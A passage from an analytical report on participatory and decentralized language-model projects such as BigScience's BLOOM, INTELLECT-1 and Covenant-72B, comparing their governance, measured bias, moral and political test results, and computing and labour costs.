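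BLOOM carries the same risk, since its licence allows commercial use. By contrast, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, then refused to share the recordings with companies, because they wanted any resulting technology to benefit Māori people and to be built by them. Birhane and colleagues count this kind of refusal as participation. BigScience's plan for regional data hosts would have allowed similar conditions, but the project only partly carried it out. A GPU owner can refuse too, but a developer can get the same computing power from someone else, which would not have been possible with the recordings.

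Birhane and colleagues add that even well-run participation cannot replace democratic government. Volunteers have only the role a project gives them, without the rights that citizens have over the institutions that govern them. This is true of both a BigScience working group and a blockchain vote. The 13 restrictions in BigScience's licence covered matters such as policing and asylum, on which voters might expect to have a say, although BigScience never claimed to make law and the licence required users to obey existing laws.

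### Who should decide about a general-purpose model

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) that there is a "participatory ceiling" on how much power communities can have over a general-purpose language model itself, because it has no defined group of affected people to consult. Better organization might not solve this problem, since almost anyone might use the model or be affected by it. Participatory projects usually start with a particular place or task, such as a food bank that needs a way to assign deliveries, so the organizers can work out who is affected and ask them.

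They illustrate the difficulty with a teacher who is asked whether it matters more that a model is respectful or that it conveys clear intentions. She could answer, but she would have to imagine many situations she knows nothing about. But if her school were considering an AI tutor for her class, she could discuss its risks in detail.

Suresh and colleagues apply the argument to open-source communities as well as companies, since someone at the centre still has to organize building one model for everyone. BigScience partly avoided this problem by dividing the work into smaller, concrete questions. A Basque speaker, for example, looked at Basque web pages and decided which were spam, and did not have to define good text for the whole world. The licence was harder because participants had to imagine every possible misuse, and some of their restrictions turned out to be too broad.

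Smaller questions did not make the participants representative, however. Nobody had elected the one contributor credited with helping to set the Bengali filters, and there was no obvious way to consult the millions of other Bengali speakers. BigScience could offer the good defence that a fluent volunteer was better than an engineer who could not read Bengali, but knowing the language does not give the volunteer authority to speak for others who use it.

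Compute-only projects have a clearly defined group of contributors, but it is the wrong group to make decisions about the model. If Covenant AI had let its peers vote on the training data, the voters would have been at least 70 people and companies, each with access to eight B200 GPUs. They might have chosen well, but having access to GPUs gave them no special knowledge of the people who would use the model.

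Suresh and colleagues propose a "subfloor", a layer between the general model and its applications. Charities, unions or local governments would run it for one field, such as medicine. For example, patient groups could pool recordings of different dialects and use them to improve and test a shared tool for transcribing medical appointments. Each clinic would then decide with its patients whether to use the tool. A subfloor that tried to represent every English speaker would run into the original problem again, so organizers would have to keep the scope narrow.

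The strongest argument for the decentralized projects is probably that their permissive licences would let a patients' organization fork a model without asking permission, so it would not matter much that the GPU owners had no say. The organization would still inherit the model's weaknesses, including biases, which Suresh and colleagues point out remain after fine-tuning. Taking part would also demand time from people who may have little to spare.

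They also describe how a group could pressure the original developers. A single journalist has little chance of getting her articles removed from a training set, but publishers and writers acting through a union could demand that developers remove their work or pay for it. Unlike GPU owners who switch off their machines, they would withdraw something that affects what a model learns. With Covenant-72B, the publishers and writers would have had to approach both Covenant AI and the makers of DCLM, the model's web collection.

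## Whether participation changed how the models behave

BigScience's volunteers changed BLOOM's languages, filters and licence, but it is harder to tell whether they changed how the model behaves. For example, one contributor's settings removed 5 per cent of the Basque web pages, which may have improved BLOOM's Basque, worsened it or had no effect.

Ideally, researchers would compare BLOOM's answers with those a second BLOOM gave to the same questions, where a small team had built the second model in the same year, at the same size and with the same budget, without consulting anyone. Nobody built one, so researchers can only compare BLOOM with models that differ from it in many ways besides participation.

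A little notation makes the problem clearer. Let $f(g, z)$ be a model's average score on some test. The value of $g$ is 1 if outsiders took part in the decisions and 0 if they did not, and $z$ stands for everything that participation did not cause, such as the budget, the date and the number of parameters. The gap between a participatory model and an ordinary one is then

$$f(1, z_1) - f(0, z_0) = \underbrace{f(1, z_1) - f(0, z_1)}_{\text{effect of participation}} + \underbrace{f(0, z_1) - f(0, z_0)}_{\text{effect of everything else}}.$$

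Testing two existing models measures only the total on the left. If $z_1$ and $z_0$ are very different, the total provides little evidence about participation.

Participation can affect a model's behavior through its training data. If volunteers added Swahili texts, for example, an analyst who compared only models trained on identical data would miss the effect of those texts.

### What BLOOM could do in its smaller languages

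An effect is most likely to show up in how BLOOM handles different languages, because outsiders clearly changed the list of languages. In 2022, Le Scao and colleagues showed BLOOM one example of a translation and then asked it to translate other sentences. They scored how closely each result matched a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. They compared BLOOM with a version of M2M-100, an earlier model built only for translation, that had less than 1 per cent of BLOOM's parameters.

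| Translation | BLOOM | M2M-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| French to English | 45.6 | 37.2 |
| Bengali to English | 29.9 | 22.9 |
| English to Bengali | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| Swahili to English | 37.4 | 30.4 |
| English to Swahili | 20.5 | 26.9 |
| Yoruba to English | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| English to Yoruba | 2.6 | 2.2 |

BLOOM translated well from Swahili but was worse than M2M-100 at translating into it, and it was close to useless for Yoruba. ROOTS has more than twice as much Swahili as Yoruba, and almost half of the Swahili came from websites that participants had picked. Their choices may well have made a difference, but nobody has trained a version of BLOOM without those websites to check. Le Scao and colleagues attribute the poor translation between Swahili and Yoruba to a shortage of text, which they put at under 50,000 tokens per language. That figure is inconsistent with the 236 megabytes of Swahili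 and 90 megabytes of Yoruba they list elsewhere.

Being on BigScience's official language list was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. BLOOM translated well from Galician, which was not on the list, because Galician closely resembles Portuguese and other languages with plenty of text. The model was more useful to Galician speakers than to speakers of Yoruba, which BigScience had deliberately included.

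In another test, the researchers looked for grammatical knowledge inside BLOOM by training a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal calculations whether a sentence had a feature such as a plural subject. The classifier scored 0.36 for Yoruba, below the 0.43 for random guessing. It scored 0.59 for Bambara, slightly above the English result, although ROOTS had only about 390 kilobytes of Bambara text. Scores varied so much between features that small differences mean little, and for the full-sized BLOOM the scores had no significant relationship with the amount of training text.

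BLOOM also summarized articles better than OPT-175B, a mostly English model of about the same size, in a test covering nine of BigScience's larger languages. This result is weaker evidence that participation mattered. The organizers thought a small team with a filtered web collection could have trained a multilingual model, and such a collection would have had plenty of Spanish and Chinese.

Later models outperformed BLOOM without being organized the same way. Aya's developers reported in 2024 that their model beat BLOOMZ, BLOOM's fine-tuned version, on most tests while covering about twice as many languages. Aya used examples written by volunteers, but it started from mT5, a Google model trained on web text in 101 languages. However, BigScience had included several African languages in ROOTS, BLOOM's training data, by 2022 that are missing from mT5's training text, probably including Twi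 and Bambara.

### How BLOOMZ kept some choices and undid others

The work on BLOOMZ began with a set of English prompts called P3. At a series of events, BigScience participants wrote more than 2,000 prompts for over 170 existing datasets, covering tasks such as answering questions and judging whether a review was positive. They left out datasets with harmful content. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues then added 30 multilingual datasets to P3 to create xP3 (*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, 2022).

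Participants therefore had a real part in BLOOMZ's post-training, but a team of 19 researchers at 13 organizations, including Hugging Face and Google, made the final choices. The team gave mostly technical reasons for them. For example, it limited xP3 to BLOOM's 46 languages so that it could study how skills carry over between languages, although it thought mT5 would probably have done better with data in all 101 of its own languages. Diversity, one of the charter's values, may have influenced BLOOMZ indirectly, since the team copied the language mix of ROOTS. It is hard to find a decision about BLOOMZ that would have been different without the charter.

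The extra training used 13 billion tokens, less than 4 per cent as many as pre-training. For a prompt $x$ with the correct answer $y$, training reduced

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. In "Translate to English: Je t'aime.", only the answer "I love you." counts towards the loss. Dividing by the length gives a one-word answer as much weight as a long paragraph.

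This small amount of training changed BLOOM's behaviour a great deal. Without it, BLOOM scored close to chance on several multilingual tests when given only an instruction and no examples. BLOOMZ scored 53 per cent on XNLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score 33. Post-training still preserved some effects of the earlier choices. A version that the team fine-tuned only on English tasks also improved in other languages, so it must have been drawing on what BLOOM learned in pre-training. On two of the tests, BLOOMZ still did best in languages with a lot of text in ROOTS, such as English, Spanish and French.

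Despite the project's work on languages, the finetuning that produced BLOOMZ favoured English in some ways. About 39 per cent of xP3, the finetuning dataset, is English, compared with 30 per cent of ROOTS, and all of its instructions are in English, even for tasks in other languages. When human translators put the XNLI instructions into the language of each task, BLOOMZ's score fell from 53 to about 40 per cent, so a Hindi speaker would have got better results by giving instructions in English. Training on machine-translated prompts raised the score on human-translated instructions to 44 per cent but lowered the score on English ones to 49. Twi and some other African languages appeared in xP3 only in translation exercises, so BLOOMZ was not trained to answer questions in them.

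BLOOMZ gave short answers because most of the answers in xP3, the dataset used to fine-tune it, were single sentences. Nobody seems to have intended this. On a programming test, BLOOMZ wrote 70 per cent fewer characters than BLOOM and solved fewer problems at the first attempt (12.1 against 15.5 per cent). Hundreds of people had helped to choose BLOOM's training data, but the format of some old academic datasets used in fine-tuning had more effect on how BLOOMZ answered.

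BLOOMZ also handled tasks in languages that BigScience had not intended to include. Thai made up about 0.006 per cent of a sample of the training text, but fine-tuning improved the Thai results on XNLI.

Sutawika and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 the same way to make mT0. mT0 has 13 billion parameters to BLOOMZ's 176 billion, but it scored higher on three of four multilingual tests with English instructions. The researchers attribute this to mT5's different design and its longer pre-training, on about a trillion tokens. Differences in size, design and training time can easily hide any benefit from carefully chosen text.

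### Tests for stereotypes

Le Scao and colleagues tested BLOOM for social bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,677 sentence pairs in English and French. The sentences in a pair differ only in the group they mention, as in "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive". The researchers prompted BLOOM to choose the more likely or realistic sentence and counted how often it picked the stereotype. A model with no preference would pick it half the time.

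BLOOM picked the stereotype 49.8 per cent of the time in English and 50.6 per cent in French. The highest figures were for religion, at 53.8 and 53.0 per cent. Le Scao and colleagues took the overall result to suggest that BLOOM was unbiased, but a model that could not do the task would also score about 50 per cent. That may be what happened here, because BLOOM's average on several other English tests in the same paper was close to chance when it had to follow a prompt.

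The test had other limits. Its designers built it for a different type of model, and other researchers criticized some of the original sentence pairs, which later editors partly corrected. It also covered only two of BLOOM's 46 languages, so it couldn't show whether the speakers who set the Bengali filters made the model fairer in Bengali. On HELM, a separate set of English tests, BLOOM was among the best models for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average. These mixed results don't suggest that BigScience produced an unusually unbiased model.

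Better multilingual tests came later, partly from BigScience participants. For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited their first contributors through a large open project to build a multilingual model, almost certainly BigScience. Twenty speakers of eight languages started the work, and 43 people eventually contributed. They recorded 304 stereotypes recognized in 37 regions and translated them into 16 languages. Whether or not participation in BigScience changed BLOOM's values, it helped produce a way to measure models' values.

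For each stereotype, they wrote a contrasting statement and compared how probable a model found the two. If $B$ is the shared beginning, $S$ the rest of the stereotype and $C$ the rest of the contrast, the bias score is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\log P(S \mid B) - \frac{1}{|C|}\log P(C \mid B).$$

With "nail polish is for girls" and a contrast ending in "boys", a positive score means that the model finds "girls" more probable.

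The researchers then checked whether the scores differed between kinds of stereotype, such as those about gender and those about age. In English, 69 per cent of these comparisons showed a significant difference for BLOOM, compared with 70 to 72 per cent for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2. BLOOM's bias was therefore about as uneven as that of the two companies' models, although its CrowS-Pairs results had looked much the same in every category. The figures measure only how uneven the bias was, not which model was the most biased.

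Mitchell and colleagues also asked five instruction-tuned models whether they agreed with each stereotype and, in a separate experiment, whether they disagreed. A 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ often answered no to both. It may have tended to say no regardless of the question, in which case we can learn little about its values from either answer. None of the models consistently gave meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi, four languages that BigScience had deliberately included.

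### Moral and political surveys

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi et al., 2023) surveyed 28 models on 1,367 moral choices. In about half, one option was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of hitting him. The others were hard, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. The models included six versions of BLOOMZ, the largest with 7.1 billion parameters.

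The wording of a question can change a model's answer, so the researchers asked each one in six forms. They used three styles of question and put the two options in both orders. If a model chose option *a* $n_q$ times out of *M* answers to form *q*, its estimated preference for that option was

$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q=1}^{6}\frac{n_q}{M}.$$

They collected ten answers to each form of the hard questions and five for the easy ones.

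Most models chose the sensible option in the easy cases. The two smallest BLOOMZ versions were unusually uncertain, probably because of their size, since the smallest models from Google and OpenAI were also uncertain. In the hard cases, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often had clear preferences and agreed closely. The open models, including BLOOMZ, Google's Flan-T5 and Meta's OPT-IML, formed a separate cluster with two commercial models from AI21 Labs.

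BLOOMZ did not stand apart from Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which companies made without a comparable workshop. It might have if BigScience's governance had given it a distinctive moral outlook. The open models were all post-trained on collections of academic tasks, while most of the commercial models with strong preferences had also learned from people's judgements about which answers were better. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference in preferences, but they did not test it by training models both ways. On this evidence, the kind of post-training predicts a model's answers to moral questions better than the way its makers chose the pre-training text. But the survey was in English, so it could have missed differences that appear only in Vietnamese or Igbo.

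*Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) compared the moral scores of the smallest BLOOMZ model, with 560 million parameters, with people's answers to two international surveys. The paper emphasizes the positive correlations, but in one set of results the correlation ranged from −0.25 to 0.28 depending on the wording of the prompt, so the model could seem to agree or disagree with people's moral views.

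Political tests also suggest that post-training affects how models behave. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that chat models scored left of centre on three popular political quizzes, while base models, which had only been pre-trained, scored close to the centre. Base models often gave incoherent answers, which may have pulled their scores towards the middle. They also leaned very slightly left on the study's other three methods.

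Even a clear result from surveying a model might not carry over to ordinary use, as Project Tapestry found with its culturally specific training. For example, it might not show up when a user asks for help with a eulogy.

### What the decentralized projects tested

The teams behind the decentralized models mostly tested reasoning and knowledge. Prime Intellect tested INTELLECT-2 on mathematics, programming and science problems, and found small gains over QwQ-32B, the model it was built from, in the subjects covered by its training. Covenant AI also tested mainly general knowledge and reasoning. There seem to be no published tests of bias, refusals or moral views for INTELLECT-1, INTELLECT-2, Consilience or Covenant-72B.

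Such tests would have been premature for Consilience. Its first checkpoint did no better than guessing on knowledge questions, so its answers to a political quiz would probably have been noise. The chat version of Covenant-72B would be a better model to test. If it refused more requests than another model of its size, the most likely explanation would be Covenant AI's choice of fine-tuning examples.

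Nous Research measures refusals in its Hermes models with an internal test called RefusalBench, described in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025). The test has 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 classified each answer as a refusal or not. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories, including harm to minors and suicide, where Nous counted a refusal as the right answer. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, compared with 17.7 for GPT-4o and 11.3 for GPT-5.

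Nous decided which requests Hermes 4 should answer, wrote the test and chose the three exceptions. Hermes 4 was not trained in a volunteer GPU run, but it is an example of the developer setting this part of a model's values.

### A constitution written by the public

The best evidence that outsiders can change a model's values comes from *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), rather than from BigScience or the decentralized projects. Researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained two models that differed only in the written principles they learned from.

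The experiment used Constitutional AI, in which a model judges pairs of answers against a list of principles called a constitution, and training then favours the answers that fit better. Anthropic staff had put together the "Standard" constitution, partly from sources like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the "Public" constitution, the team recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data.

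The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. The team supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The team then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals it could not implement through training, such as having the AI report crimes.

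The software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The team ranked each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

If 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other support a statement, its score is 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. That is below the effective cut-off of 0.723, so the statement fails, even if the first group is twice as large, which means 83 per cent of all participants agree. A statement with 90 and 85 per cent support scores 0.765 and passes.

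The team kept enough statements to match the 95 distinct ideas in the Standard constitution, merged similar ones, and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The Public constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessible answers, including for people with disabilities, and described good behaviour more often than it forbade bad behaviour.

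Both models had the same pre-training data, human feedback, training prompts, number of steps and random seeds. They scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the Public model and 72.4 for the Standard model) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. Their harm scores differed by 22 Elo points, which means one model would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues label this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

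The models differed more in social bias. The team measured this with a test called BBQ, which might describe an old man and a young man and ask which of them struggled with a phone, without giving enough information to tell. The Public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability, which its constitution specifically mentioned.

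When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the Public model explained the evidence, while the Standard model refused to answer. The Public model declined to answer political opinion questions more often, apparently because many people in the representative public sample that helped make it wanted an impartial model. As a result, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal.

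The participants had influence as a group, since different principles led to different behaviour. The 275 statements received an average of at most about 140 votes each, so one or two people could also have decided whether a statement near the cut-off was kept. But the team wrote the starting statements, removed others and set the cut-off. Participants could not discuss the statements with each other or decide what to do when two principles conflicted.

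The team trained only one model on each constitution, so it could not measure how much the results would vary between repeated runs. The Public constitution also repeated itself less and used more positive wording than the other, which may account for some of the reduction in bias. Staff at Anthropic might have got the same result by writing a similar document themselves. The experiment shows that the chosen principles affected the model, but not that only the public could have supplied them.

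*C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such a model follows individual principles in its constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the result as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score reduces that problem for the two voting groups, but it would do little for a small religious minority spread across both.

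### Why BLOOM and INTELLECT-1 make a poor comparison

In the notation of the ideal experiment, Huang and colleagues made $z_1$ and $z_0$ almost equal, so nearly all of the gap between their models must come from the constitutions or from chance. A comparison of BLOOM with INTELLECT-1 would lack this advantage. BLOOM has about 18 times as many parameters and came out more than two years earlier. BigScience built it to cover 46 languages, whereas Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on largely English data, mainly to show that training over the internet could work. INTELLECT-1's post-training also used outputs from Meta's Llama.

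If INTELLECT-1 answered a question about religion more politely than BigScience's model, the difference could come from Llama, newer web text or the preference training. BigScience's consensus rule would be a much less likely explanation. Testing the models on more questions would measure the difference more precisely but would not separate these causes.

Researchers could still run a small version of the missing experiment by training one model on ROOTS as it is and another on a copy with the participants' Swahili websites replaced by the same amount of Swahili from an ordinary web crawl. BigScience kept its sources separate until late in the process, so a team with access to the full collection could make the swap fairly easily. Models with about a billion parameters, the size BigScience used for many of its design tests, would be affordable to train several times, but they might be too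 weak in Swahili for the difference to show.

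## What each form of participation cost

BigScience's volunteers gave mainly their time, and the French public paid for the computer. In the decentralized runs, the people who lent hardware covered most of the computing cost, and small teams of staff did the rest of the work.

### The computing behind BLOOM

BigScience received its time on Jean Zay as a grant, so the published dollar values are estimates, and they differ. ITPro Today's *Meet BLOOM* values the grant at $3 million, while Elizabeth Gibney's *Open-source language AI challenges big tech's models* (2022), a news article in Nature, values it at $7 million. BLOOM's model card once gave the cost of training as $7–15 million. In *Training cost estimate*, a user named teven changed this to $2–5 million in cloud computing, including preliminary experiments. The username probably belongs to Teven Le Scao, the first author of the BLOOM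 paper, so the lower figures seem more reliable.

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that BLOOM's final training run took 118 days on an average of 384 A100 GPUs, or 1,082,990 GPU-hours. All of BigScience's experiments took 3.46 million GPU-hours, about two thirds of them on older V100 GPUs. The final model accounted for 37 per cent of the electricity that the experiments used, and a trial model with 104 billion parameters accounted for another 23 per cent.

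Participation probably added little to the computing bill, because a small team would also have had to test designs and train the final model. Data processing, tokenization, benchmarking and similar jobs used only 5 per cent of the electricity. BigScience may have experimented more than a company would have. Its total emissions from running the processors were 2.7 times those of the final run, while Meta estimated a ratio of about two for OPT, its model of similar size. But BigScience released several of the smaller models, so other people could use some of that work.

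BLOOM's final run used 433 megawatt-hours, compared with 324 for OPT and 1,287 for GPT-3. But it emitted only 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with OPT's 70, because France's electricity is low in carbon. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, applies the average carbon intensity of US electricity to every model, which puts BLOOM at about 180 tonnes and OPT at about 137. Luccioni and colleagues also counted the manufacture of the machines and the power they draw when idle, which raised BLOOM's total from 25 to 50.5 tonnes and the whole workshop's to about 124.

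### The computing behind the decentralized runs

The 30 providers for INTELLECT-1 lent up to 14 machines (112 H100 GPUs) at once over 42 days. If all 14 had run throughout, they would have supplied almost 113,000 GPU-hours. The real total was lower because the run started with four machines.

Machines lost some of this time because they were far apart. Jaghouar and colleagues found that machines spread over three continents spent 17 per cent of their time exchanging results, compared with 4 per cent when all were in the United States. The team also paused the run whenever a new machine joined, because joining without a pause caused small jumps in the new machine's error. Copying the model to the new machine took 30 to 60 minutes. If 13 machines waited for an hour, they lost 104 GPU-hours.

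Covenant AI later reduced waiting to about 5.5 per cent of the time, for a model seven times as large. But because it let anyone join, the system discarded about 31 per cent of the updates that peers submitted. Some of the rejected peers may have copied others' work instead of training, so the share of computing wasted may be lower.

### The price of joining Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues do not report how many GPU-hours a peer with the required eight B200s spent, but their other figures allow an estimate. In each round, a peer trained for 30 steps on batches of 192 texts, each 2,048 tokens long. With 16.9 peers contributing on average, the number of rounds needed for 1.1 trillion tokens was about

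$$\frac{1.1 \times 10^{12}}{16.9 \times 30 \times 192 \times 2{,}048} \approx 5{,}520.$$

At 21.17 minutes per round, that makes about 81 days in all. A peer who stayed for the whole run would have spent

$$5{,}520 \times \frac{21.17}{60} \times 8 \approx 15{,}600 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

This estimate ignores interruptions and assumes participation stayed near its average. If every round had included the maximum of 20 updates, a peer would have used about 13,200 GPU-hours.

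A peer's cost in dollars depends on the hourly price of renting a GPU. Dividing ITPro Today's value for the BLOOM grant by the GPU-hours in the final run gives $2.77 per GPU-hour. At that rate, a peer would have paid about $43,000. This is probably too low, because the B200 is much newer and faster than BLOOM's A100s. At an assumed $5 per hour, the total would be about $78,000, and each additional dollar per hour would add $15,600.

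Participants did not have to stay for the whole run, however. One round took 2.8 GPU-hours, or about $14 at the same assumed rate. A newcomer also had to download the model first, which would have been about 145 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. This would have taken almost 40 minutes at 500 megabits per second, the download speed that Lidin and colleagues assumed for their peers. A university department could have afforded to take part for a day, but probably not for 81 days.

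The table puts the runs side by side. The figures for Covenant-72B are estimates that count only the updates the system used.

| Model | Hardware | Duration | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BLOOM | 384 A100s on average | 118 days | 1,083,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s | 42 days | Under 113,000 |
| INTELLECT-2 | A central cluster and mixed contributed GPUs | 2 weeks | Not published |
| Covenant-72B | About 135 B200s on average | About 81 days | About 263,000 |

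Including the rejected submissions could raise the total for Covenant-72B to 380,000 GPU-hours, worth $1.9 million at $5 an hour. That is close to the lower estimates for BLOOM. But dozens of owners split the cost of Covenant-72B, each hoping to earn back their share.

### What the contributors earned

INTELLECT-1's providers seem to have received only thanks. Jaghouar and colleagues call them "compute sponsors" and name them in the acknowledgements.

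For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect designed a system that rewarded valid batches of answers, but its report gives no amounts. The woman with four RTX 3090s would have needed about $95 to cover the electricity for running all four for two weeks at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each card draws about 350 watts at full load, so together they would use about 470 kilowatt-hours in that time.

Covenant AI's peers earned rewards through Bittensor, but Lidin and colleagues do not publish the amounts either. A peer renting GPUs at $5 an hour would have needed about $14 worth of tokens per round to break even. It would also have risked the token's price falling, as it did after Covenant AI left the network.

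Jaghouar and colleagues expect payment to attract far more hardware in the future. They point out that Bitcoin grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts of computing in 12 years. This growth is a good argument that people will supply machines for money, but Bitcoin miners do a single standard calculation and can sell their reward on a large market. The organizers of a training run also have to persuade somebody to value the model.

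### Staff and unpaid work

BigScience depended on two Hugging Face employees, one full-time and one part-time, to manage the programme. Akiki and colleagues write that planning would have been even harder without them, and strongly recommend that similar projects fund these jobs early. Other Hugging Face employees worked on the project, but the organizers give no total for their hours or salaries.

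They do not report how many hours the volunteers worked either, but a rough calculation shows how large this cost might have been. If an hour of a volunteer's time was worth $50, the 365 people with traceable contributions would have matched the $3 million grant by working 164 hours each on average, or just over two hours a week for a year and a half. Some surely did much less, but those who loaded more than a hundred datasets or chaired a working group probably did much more. The unpaid labour may therefore have been worth as much as the supercomputer time.

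The organizers knew they could have trained a multilingual model with far fewer people. They accepted the extra work because they wanted people outside the best-funded American companies to help define and question the technology. They also let participants in the cataloguing events list any language resource useful for their own work, even if BLOOM was unlikely to need it.

Besides BLOOM and ROOTS, the BigScience workshop led to at least 16 papers and a consortium, funded by the European Commission, for models that combine speech and text. It also gave lawyers, philosophers and engineers a rare chance to work directly on the same problems. But every additional subject made the project harder to plan, because many of the groups needed each other's results. The organizers also didn't know in advance how many people would join or what they could do.

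The decentralized projects had much smaller teams. The INTELLECT-1 report lists 12 authors, the INTELLECT-2 report 13 and the Covenant-72B report nine, and some of those authors worked for other organizations. Author lists are a rough guide to staffing, and none of the reports gives salaries. Still, coordinating a dozen engineers takes much less labour than coordinating 30 working groups. The companies also saved labour by using datasets that others had already collected and filtered.

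### What a volunteer needed

The linguist who added his language to BLOOM mainly needed free time. If he spent three hours a week on it for six months, he gave about 78 hours, worth $3,900 at the same assumed rate of $50 an hour. That is about 40 times the GPU owner's electricity bill, but a small fraction of the cost of staying in Covenant-72B from start to finish. A linguist in Nairobi might put a lower dollar value on his time and still find it harder to spare, since he could not charge anyone for it.

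A BigScience participant also needed good English, since most of the discussion took place in it. Someone fluent in Bambara and French who knew little English could have judged Bambara web pages well but would have struggled to follow an argument about how to filter them. A GPU owner who contributed only compute had to understand installation instructions and error messages, but didn't have to persuade anyone in a second language.

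Connectivity was less of a problem for the volunteer, who could read documents and write comments over a slow connection and catch up after a power cut. Only the live calls needed a better connection.

INTELLECT-2 accepted consumer graphics cards but required a fast internet connection. Contributors downloaded each new 62-gigabyte version of the model at an average of about 590 megabits per second. Over a home connection of 50 megabits per second, the download would have taken two hours and 45 minutes. The training cluster finished a step in about 22 minutes, so several newer versions would probably have existed by then. The relay servers kept only the latest five versions, and the system usually rejected answers generated with outdated versions. Many people who owned suitable cards therefore could not have contributed much.

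### How long the work took

BigScience began in January 2021 and released BLOOM in July 2022. Training took less than four months of that time. Participants spent the 14 months or so before training recruiting people, testing designs, collecting text and writing the rules, and the data groups still had to do much of their work in parallel.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 between 10 October and 22 November 2024, and ran its INTELLECT-2 experiments over two weeks. These figures exclude the time spent developing the software, so they understate how long the companies' work took. Prime Intellect, for example, had to build a way for machines to join and leave a run, and Covenant AI drew on earlier work on compression and on scoring strangers' updates. Teams can reuse this software, however. A new participatory project could reuse BigScience's contracts and filtering tools, but it would still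 need to find speakers and give them time to disagree.

### How capable the models were

BLOOM was trained on 366 billion tokens, a normal amount for its time and slightly more than the roughly 300 billion used for GPT-3 in 2020. Le Scao and colleagues describe its results as competitive, with further gains after fine-tuning.

The standards for training language models changed during BigScience. In March 2022, the month BLOOM's training began, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. They recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, and BLOOM was trained on two. Meta trained even the 7-billion-parameter version of its first Llama models, released in February 2023, on a trillion tokens.

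A common rule of thumb makes it easier to compare budgets across different chips. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

basic arithmetic operations. The table applies this to BLOOM and to four models that Lidin and colleagues tested on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations (10²³) | MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
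| BLOOM | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 | Not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 | 65.6 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.6 | 32.7 |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 | 67.1 |

Training Covenant-72B took about a quarter more arithmetic than training BLOOM but far fewer GPU-hours, because each B200 did about five times as much per hour as BLOOM's A100s. Covenant AI also used its arithmetic more efficiently by training a smaller model on three times as much text. Covenant-72B would almost certainly beat BLOOM on MMLU, but most of the difference would come from newer training methods and better-filtered English data, and much less from whether anyone had consulted volunteers.

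BigScience could not easily have copied this recipe. With the same computing budget, it could have trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 920 billion tokens, 2.5 times as much text as BLOOM was trained on. The data groups had already needed OSCAR to make up a shortage. To find that much more text, they would probably have had to rely more on web crawls, which would have reduced the share from sources that participants chose. Careful data selection is therefore harder today than it was in 2022.

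Covenant AI compared Covenant-72B mainly with older models. One of them, LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, scored lower on MMLU but higher on five of the seven tests in the comparison. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage, LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3 and Covenant-72B scored 80.6. Covenant-72B still did well for its amount of training, since LLaMA-2-70B had trained on almost twice as much text.

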